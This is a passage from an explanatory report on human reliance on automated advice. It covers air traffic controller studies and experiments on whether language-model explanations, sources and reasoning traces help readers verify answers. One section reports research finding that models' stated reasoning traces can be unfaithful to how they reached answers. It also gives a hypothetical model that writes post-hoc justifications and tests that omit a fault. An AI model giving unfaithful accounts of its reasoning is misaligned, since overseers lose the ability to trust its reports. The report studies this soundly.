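Controllers' inconsistency is a more likely explanation. Westin analysed how controllers had solved repeated conflicts without advice. Most were consistent in their general approach, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind the other, but not in details such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. They also disagreed with each other about the solutions.

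The display can also change which solution a controller prefers. Nine trainees tried a diagram that gave more information about the two conflicting aircraft. They understood it better than a simpler version, and they more often solved conflicts by changing an aircraft's speed, sometimes along with its heading. A controller who judges proposals by what they would have done can therefore apply a different standard when the display changes, even if the traffic is the same.

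### Personalised advice and transparency together

A European Union project called MAHALO tested whether advice should resemble the controller's own solutions, include an explanation, or both. Westin and colleagues ran the project's two simulations, in Italy and Sweden, using the three displays described earlier: a bare line, a diagram of the conflict zones, and the diagram with a text explanation.

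Accounts of the project differ on how many controllers took part. Westin and colleagues report 34, of whom they analysed 32. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues report 35 in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (2023) and 36 in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (2023).

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without help. Four to six weeks later, they received advice on two of those conflicts, A and B, in 18 runs that covered every combination of display and advice. The advice came in three kinds:

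- Personalised advice followed patterns in the controller's own earlier solutions.
- Group-average advice came from a neural network that had learned from many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advice ignored the controllers' preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

Controllers could accept the advice unchanged, adjust it by a few degrees, or make larger changes such as turning the aircraft the other way. They also rated how much they agreed with the advice and whether they understood why the system suggested it.

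| Conflict | Acceptance | Agreement | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised advice usually unchanged, other kinds usually nudged | Highest for optimised advice | No significant difference |
| Italy, B | No significant difference | Depended on the display | No significant difference |
| Sweden, A | Personalised advice usually unchanged, other kinds often altered | Lowest for group-average advice | Apparently lowest for group-average advice |
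| Sweden, B | Optimised advice often altered, other kinds usually unchanged | Lowest for optimised advice | Apparently lowest for optimised advice |

No kind of advice did best throughout. One reason is that "optimised" meant different things in the two countries. In Italy, the optimised advice came about 20 seconds into the scenario and proposed a turn of around 15 degrees, which would leave 6 to 8 miles between the aircraft. In Sweden, it came after more than a minute and a half and aimed for over 10 miles. The researchers had given the program different options to choose from, so even an optimal solution depended on earlier decisions about what to optimise.

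The personalised advice may also have been a poor match for how each controller worked. Westin and colleagues had too little data to train a separate network for each controller, so they built the personal models from only six solutions per conflict, and most controllers' solutions varied. For conflict A in Italy, the controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the advice based on their own records. Perhaps the records did not capture how they worked, or perhaps people who see a good solution tend to think they would have chosen it.

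#### Why a clearer display could lower agreement

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond more favourably to more transparent advice. The display had no significant overall effect, and the differences they found tended to go in the opposite direction.

The researchers then divided the controllers in each simulation into two equal groups, based on how close the distance they usually kept between aircraft was to the distance the optimised advice aimed for. With more transparency, the closer group generally responded to this advice at least as favourably as before, while the farther group generally responded less favourably.

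When controllers in Italy had the text explanation for conflict B, at least half of the closer group kept the planned distance, while the typical controller in the farther group changed it by 2.6 miles. In Sweden, the typical change was 1.1 miles in the closer group and 3.2 miles in the farther group.

The text explanation included the planned distance between the aircraft, which the line alone did not show. Suppose one controller prefers to leave 7 miles between aircraft and another prefers 10. Both might accept advice to turn right by 15 degrees. If the text adds that the aircraft will pass 6.6 miles apart, the first controller sees that this is close to their own margin and is satisfied, while the second sees that it is more than 3 miles short and increases the turn.

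Conflict A in Italy shows such a reversal. With the bare line, the farther group agreed with the optimised advice more than the closer group did. With the full explanation, the closer group agreed more, although this difference was not statistically significant (p = .094).

The evidence for this account is suggestive. The groups had only nine members each in Italy and seven in Sweden. The researchers compared them on seven measures for each of four conflicts and three displays, a total of 84 comparisons. They found 11 significant differences, and chance alone would produce about four. For conflict A in Sweden, the groups differed mainly with the simpler displays, which does not fit the pattern.

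#### What transparency is for

Transparency did not make controllers more likely to accept advice in these simulations. Westin and colleagues argue that it should instead help controllers make an informed decision about whether a solution suits the situation. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the project, makes the same point with a thought experiment in which a system gives poor advice. Revealing how that system works should make controllers accept less of its advice.

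The simulations did not test that prediction, because the researchers varied how familiar the advice was, not whether it was right. The optimised advice always aimed for more than the 5-mile minimum, so a controller who changed 6.6 miles to 10 was not correcting a mistake. The results therefore can't be used to measure how well controllers tell good advice from bad.

The results also do not show that the controllers understood transparent advice better. Cocchioni and colleagues write in the project's guidelines that greater transparency improves understanding and so helps an operator judge whether advice suits the problem. But for conflict A in Sweden, the middle half of the controllers rated their understanding of the group-average advice between 3 and 6 out of 6 with the bare line, and between 3 and about 5 with the full explanation. Their ratings seemed to depend more on the kind of advice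 than on how much the display explained.

### When a good solution is not the controller's own

A proposal is appropriate if it suits the traffic, whether or not the controller would have chosen it. Suppose a controller usually resolves converging tracks by turning the second aircraft behind the first. An agent instead proposes keeping one of them 1,000 feet lower for ten minutes, so that neither has to detour. This proposal is unfamiliar but may well be better. On another day, the agent proposes the usual turn, but toward a thunderstorm. The controller may look at this proposal less closely because it is what they normally do.

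In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues showed 21 experts and students, in roughly equal numbers, unfamiliar solutions to air traffic conflicts. The solutions came from an algorithm that tries many sets of flight paths and keeps improving the best ones. The experts tended to prefer their own solution unless the algorithm's was better. The students weighed both solutions equally, and when the two differed, they more often doubted their own.

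The experts had some good reasons for their preference. One controller was reluctant to accept someone else's solution because they might not be able to recover quickly if it went wrong. Even if two solutions look equally safe on paper, a controller who accepts someone else's may have to work out what to watch for and what to do next while the aircraft are moving, which they would already know if they had devised it. Some experts also preferred to make small changes to several flights so that no single flight bore the whole delay, while the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft.

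These reasons bear on whether the proposal is appropriate because they concern the traffic and the controller's ability to manage it, unlike a habitual preference for turning aircraft left. Cocchioni and colleagues report that controllers rejected some valid solutions only because they did not match the controllers' own strategy. A controller can tell the difference by asking what would go wrong if they accepted the proposal. If it would lead to a lost margin, a needless delay or a plan they could not fix if it failed, they have a reason to reject it.

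#### Explaining why the advice is better

In the study by Hurter and colleagues, explanations did not help the experts much in judging whether a proposal was good. One display showed only the solution. Another added coloured areas for the safe and unsafe paths the algorithm had explored, and a third presented the solution in steps and showed alternatives. In interviews, all the experts preferred the display without an explanation, mainly because they could decide faster with it. They had up to 60 seconds to study a single conflict, which is more than a busy controller can usually spare and much more than the few seconds a pilot has to respond to a collision-avoidance advisory.

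A controller who already has a solution needs to know why the agent's is better. If the agent shows that its turn keeps two aircraft 7 miles apart, the controller learns that the turn is safe. If it also shows that the controller's own turn would bring the aircraft into conflict with a third one in eight minutes, the controller has a reason to change their mind. Westin and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for future systems, which would need to have or estimate the controller's preferred solution.

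#### The risk of imitation

A simpler way to avoid disagreement is to have the system copy the controller's style. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that the benefits were greatest when advice closely matched that style and came with little explanation, and that an effective system does not necessarily need transparency. Copying the controller may be the best way to get advice accepted, but it removes much of the value of a second opinion.

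In the earlier model, a controller and a system that are each right 80 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, are both wrong in only 4 percent of cases. If the system copies the controller perfectly, both are wrong in 20 percent of cases, and they never disagree, so the controller has no prompt to look again. Real systems would fall somewhere in between, but the more closely a system imitates the controller, the fewer of the controller's mistakes it can reveal.

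Westin warns that personalised systems can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform, and calls this an ethical matter for designers. Cocchioni and colleagues say that systems should look for the best solution while taking individual preferences into account, rather than merely replicate human decisions. When the best solution differs from those preferences, the system should give reasons.

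The timing of advice involves a similar trade-off. The same guidelines recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do, which would avoid some conflicts between the controller's solution and the system's. But then the controller would have no independent view to compare with the advice. CORDIS notes that advice also frames the problem. The MAHALO advice always moved just one aircraft, so it could steer controllers away from solutions that turn both aircraft slightly.

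#### Familiar methods with a separate safety check

A third Bluebird agent, Mallard, combines familiar tactics with its own check. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) designed it for airspace with fixed, satellite-guided routes and describe it in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*. They argue that optimised paths can satisfy every mathematical constraint and still look erratic to controllers, who may also struggle to express them in standard radio phrases. That difficulty is a real fault, because the controller has to read the proposal out to a pilot.

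Mallard therefore chooses from a ranked list of tactics that controllers know, such as sending one aircraft below another. Before it accepts a tactic, it simulates the next hour of traffic with different winds and slow pilot responses. It also simulates 15 minutes in which aircraft receive no further instructions. Assessors faulted Hawk and Falcon for failing a similar test. If the tactic causes a new conflict, Mallard tries to resolve that too or moves to the next tactic on the list.

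Because of this design, Mallard can't propose a manoeuvre that isn't on its list, and it stops at the first safe plan it finds, even if a later one would be shorter. UK controllers who went through example scenarios with the developers said that its reasoning broadly resembled their own. This similarity makes its proposals easier to follow, but doesn't by itself make them right. The developers have so far tested Mallard on only a few of the training exercises.

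For live traffic, Kent and colleagues propose a simple display of planned paths, conflicts and clearances ready to issue. Controllers could call up a second display with the detailed reasons for a decision, but would normally study it afterwards or in training. A controller who sees an unfamiliar clearance could first check that the path is safe, then ask for the reasons if there is time. The developers have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet tested whether they help controllers judge a proposal.

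## Can a language model's written explanation show a reader whether its answer is right?

Mallard's reasons come from the tactics and simulations that produced its clearance. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has learned to write from large amounts of text, and it writes its reasons the same way it writes its answer. If someone asks it which drone to send, it may reply "drone A" and add a confident paragraph about speed and battery life. That paragraph may contain a flight time the reader can look up, or it may only sound sensible.

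Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call a model's written explanation an explanation of the answer. It gives reasons why the answer is correct, which need not be the reasons the model produced it. Readers often miss this difference. When 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions, nine took its responses as more or less faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

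To judge whether a language model's answer is right, a reader needs something in the explanation that they can check. If they also want to predict the model's next answer, the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

### Explanations that let the reader check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's recommendation. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the system. If the system also draws a route, the person can trace it to check whether it crosses a wall.

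Fok and Weld compare the route to what computer scientists call a certificate, a proposed solution that is quick to check even though finding it may take a very long time. For example, it can be hard to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

How much a route proves depends on the question. A route that crosses a wall is invalid, but there may still be another way out. To tell which of three exits is closest, the reader needs the shortest routes to all three, not just a valid route to one. Similarly, the drone operator needed the scores of both drones.

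Suppose a system diagnoses cancer from a lung scan because a shadow has an irregular edge. The patient can't tell whether the edge is irregular or whether that matters. A radiologist can check the edge, but harmless scars can have irregular edges too, so finding one doesn't confirm the diagnosis. An explanation can sometimes reveal an obvious mistake, such as basing the diagnosis on a mark outside the lung, but even then the patient might have cancer.

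Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of opinion.

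#### The cost of checking

One of the five was a maze experiment by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people check an explanation when checking takes much less effort than solving the problem. Participants had to find the true exit among four, using advice that was right for 80 percent of the mazes. Some participants also saw the proposed route highlighted. When the advice was wrong, the route went through a wall.

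People who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong exits in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but the route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. A small maze is about as easy to solve as to check, so the route saves little work. In the earlier break-even calculation, a clear route through a large maze lowers k, the effort needed to check an answer.

The researchers then gave other participants the same route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". These participants accepted wrong exits more often than those who saw the highlighted route, and about as often as those who saw no explanation. The directions contained everything needed to catch the mistake, but readers had to follow them square by square. A language model's explanation is usually text too, so a reader may have to do similar work to compare it with a scan, a map or a contract.

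Making mistakes more obvious helped a great deal. When the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. As in the vehicle task, though, designers can offer this help only for mistakes the software can detect.

In an experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. The higher payment had a clearer effect here than in the vehicle experiments.

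### What people accept when a language model gives reasons

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta was right half the time. Its responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns show sensitivity and response bias, calculated from these percentages.

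| Theta's response | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.1 | −0.8 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. The differences between the rows therefore matter more than the values.

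Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, with little sign that they helped people tell the two apart. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. These sources were real and mostly accurate, which readers can't always count on.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Since people chose whether to click, the difference may partly be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

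Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its wrong answers, so readers could have refuted those answers from the explanations alone. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3 percent of those with a consistent one. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so this gap may reflect other differences between the questions.

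#### Later experiments

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which adding explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations as without them.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, on questions from the law school admission test, people who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5 percent of the time, while those who also saw a language model's explanations were right 72.5 percent.

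| What people saw | Right answer accepted | Correct after a wrong AI answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | At least 87% | Highest, but below 50% | 72.5% |

The first three rows are consistent with an AI that was right on 60 percent of the questions. For example, 0.6 × 62.5 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 48.5. The last row's figure of at least 87 percent follows from that 60 percent share and the other two entries.

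Here, language-model explanations helped with both right and wrong answers, possibly because such questions contain the facts a reader needs to check each step of the explanation. But Fok and Weld had classed written reasons for such questions as not letting readers verify the answer. Either that classification was too strict, or the newer explanations were easier to check.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately made the answers hard to check. They gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that few of them could solve. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards an answer,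 and another saw a summary of that trace. Two groups saw explanations that a second model wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments both for and against it.

| What people saw | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
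| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they told the two apart about as well as people who saw both sides. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of 7 percentage points.

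### When the readers are doctors

Unlike the participants in most of these experiments, a radiologist can check a stated reason against the scan. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The others got help from GPT-4, which gave either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

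| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnosis accepted when its explanation was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points, not significant | 80.0% for the first |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

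The group with step-by-step reasoning also did 7.2 points better than the group with only a diagnosis. Part of that gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was not significant among only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this analysis left out the cases where the format made the most difference.

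Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct mistakes. The last column of the table doesn't support this, because radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it. These figures come from only a few cases, which differed between groups. The ranked list had the worst result, although one might expect a list of alternatives to encourage doubt. Each alternative came with its own justification, and the first may have seemed strongest because it came first.

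A suggestion without an explanation can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Fluent, confident text may worsen this automation bias, but none of the studies the review identified had tested this directly.

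*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased responses greatly reduced the benefit, and having the model reason step by step did not restore it.

#### Citations that seem to support the answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology made 736 decisions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each citation supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

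| Change of answer | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up a right first answer when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians had reason to pay attention to the citations. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them saw support for its answer, and 65.8 percent of the time when they did not. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, most physicians who had started with the right answer abandoned it.

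The study doesn't show that the citations caused these changes, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supporting citations at random. A physician who already believed CORA's answer may have been more willing to see support for it. The groups that received wrong advice were also small. Still, physicians rejected wrong answers more often when they saw no support for them than when a citation seemed relevant.

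CORA was right on about 87.5 percent of those 192 questions. The physicians improved on their own performance but probably did not outperform CORA, so on similar questions they might have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

### Does the explanation describe how the model reached its answer?

Many newer models write a reasoning trace before they answer, but Palod and colleagues cite evidence that this trace can be an unreliable record of how the model worked. Studies they cite by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and by a team led by Yanda Chen in 2025 found that models' stated reasoning was unfaithful in some cases. Other work they cite found that the correctness of a trace is only loosely linked to the correctness of the answer, and that models can reach right answers through traces that make no sense to a reader. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also appear to show users summaries of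 the traces, which give readers an even less direct view of the process.

Readers can't reliably judge faithfulness by how an explanation sounds. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0 percent of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5 percent of the traces from the model that produced the answer. Kim and colleagues note that even developers find faithfulness extremely difficult to evaluate, especially without access to a model's internal workings.

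#### A false account can still support a sound check

Suppose a language model always recommends whichever drone the request lists first, then writes reasons for that choice. One request lists drone A first. The model recommends A and gives the reason that A will arrive in 12 minutes, while B needs 18. The operator confirms both times, and since only speed matters for this delivery, A is the right choice. This explanation is unfaithful, because the model would have recommended A whatever the times were, but it still gives the operator the facts needed to check the answer.

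Fok and Weld therefore argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and work out a justification later, and that justification may still be sound. A faithful explanation can also be useless for checking an answer. The thousands of weights in a large statistical model describe exactly how it produced a prediction, but no reader could use them to tell whether the prediction is right.

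The operator may conclude from the explanation that the model compares flight times, and so stop checking them. The next request is just as urgent but lists B first, and the model recommends B, with the explanation that it will use less of its battery. That is also true, but B is slower, and an operator who no longer checks flight times will send it.

The operator could test the explanation by reversing the order of the drones and asking again. If the recommendation changes, flight time did not decide it. If it stays the same, the stated reason might be faithful, but the model could also be responding to something else, such as the drone's name. Such tests are worthwhile for an operator who will use the model often, because faithful explanations help people learn where a system is likely to fail.

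### What different aids let a reader verify

Some aids make readers more cautious without giving them anything to check. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents an interface linking a model's claims to evidence, summarises earlier experiments on such aids. Highlighting uncertain words or withholding the direct answer led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but often took time and did not reliably improve their judgement overall. The aids in the table below give readers more to check.

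| Aid | What the reader can verify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whether the cited text supports the claim | Whether the source is right, current and relevant to the case |
| Visible contradiction | That at least one statement is wrong | Which statement is wrong |
| Arguments for and against | The facts behind each argument | Which argument is stronger, and whether both leave something out |
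| Test of a program | The program's output for the inputs tried | Its output for other inputs |
| Formal proof | That the conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions fit the real problem |

#### Sources

Lawyers can quickly check whether a cited case exists, but some have filed documents citing cases that a language model invented, and courts have sanctioned them. Retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents before it answers, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that an evaluation of commercial legal research tools with retrieval found false or unsupported content in 17 to 33 percent of responses, compared with at least 58 percent for general-purpose models in another study. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) found that models without retrieval struggle to produce the exact citation for a case.

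These figures measure how often the tools make errors, not how often lawyers accept them. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

A model can cite a real rule in support of a wrong answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether the deadline to appeal in a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs is 30 days. The usual limit is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. If a model said yes and cited the 30-day rule, a reader who checked the citation would find a real rule that matches the answer. To see the mistake, they would have to know that an exception might apply.

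#### Contradictions and opposing arguments

Contradictions in a model's response show a reader what to check, and Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight them. A reader can also ask the model the same question twice and compare the responses. But a model that consistently leaves out an important fact, such as a storm, will give the same wrong answer each time, so agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

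*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests explanations that give evidence without recommending a decision, such as the cases for and against a claim. This may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it, and readers must still weigh the evidence themselves. The convoy experiments showed that people who have more facts but don't know how to weigh them may reject more advice, including good advice.

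#### Tests and proofs

When a language model writes a program, the reader can run it to check the result. Suppose the program calculates the drones' scores. Drone A takes 12 minutes and uses 20 percent of its battery, so its score should be 56. If the program returns 52, it is wrong, even if the model's explanation of the code is convincing.

A passed test is weaker evidence. If a program fails for a share p of possible inputs, the probability that n randomly chosen tests all miss the fault is

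(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault affects 1 percent of inputs, 100 random tests will miss it about 37 percent of the time, and 300 will miss it about 5 percent. A reader who knows the task can do better by choosing cases likely to cause trouble, such as a storm on one route. If the model also writes the tests, it may leave the storm out of both the program and the tests, and the program will pass.

A formal proof can show that a claim holds for every input. It is written in a language precise enough for a program called a proof checker to confirm each step. Like Fok and Weld's certificate, the proof may be hard to find, but the reader doesn't have to follow it or trust the model that wrote it. The reader does have to trust the checker and understand exactly what the proof shows. For example, a proof might show that the planner always recommends the drone with the highest score. If the scoring rule ignores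 weather, the planner will send drone A into the storm even though the proof is valid.
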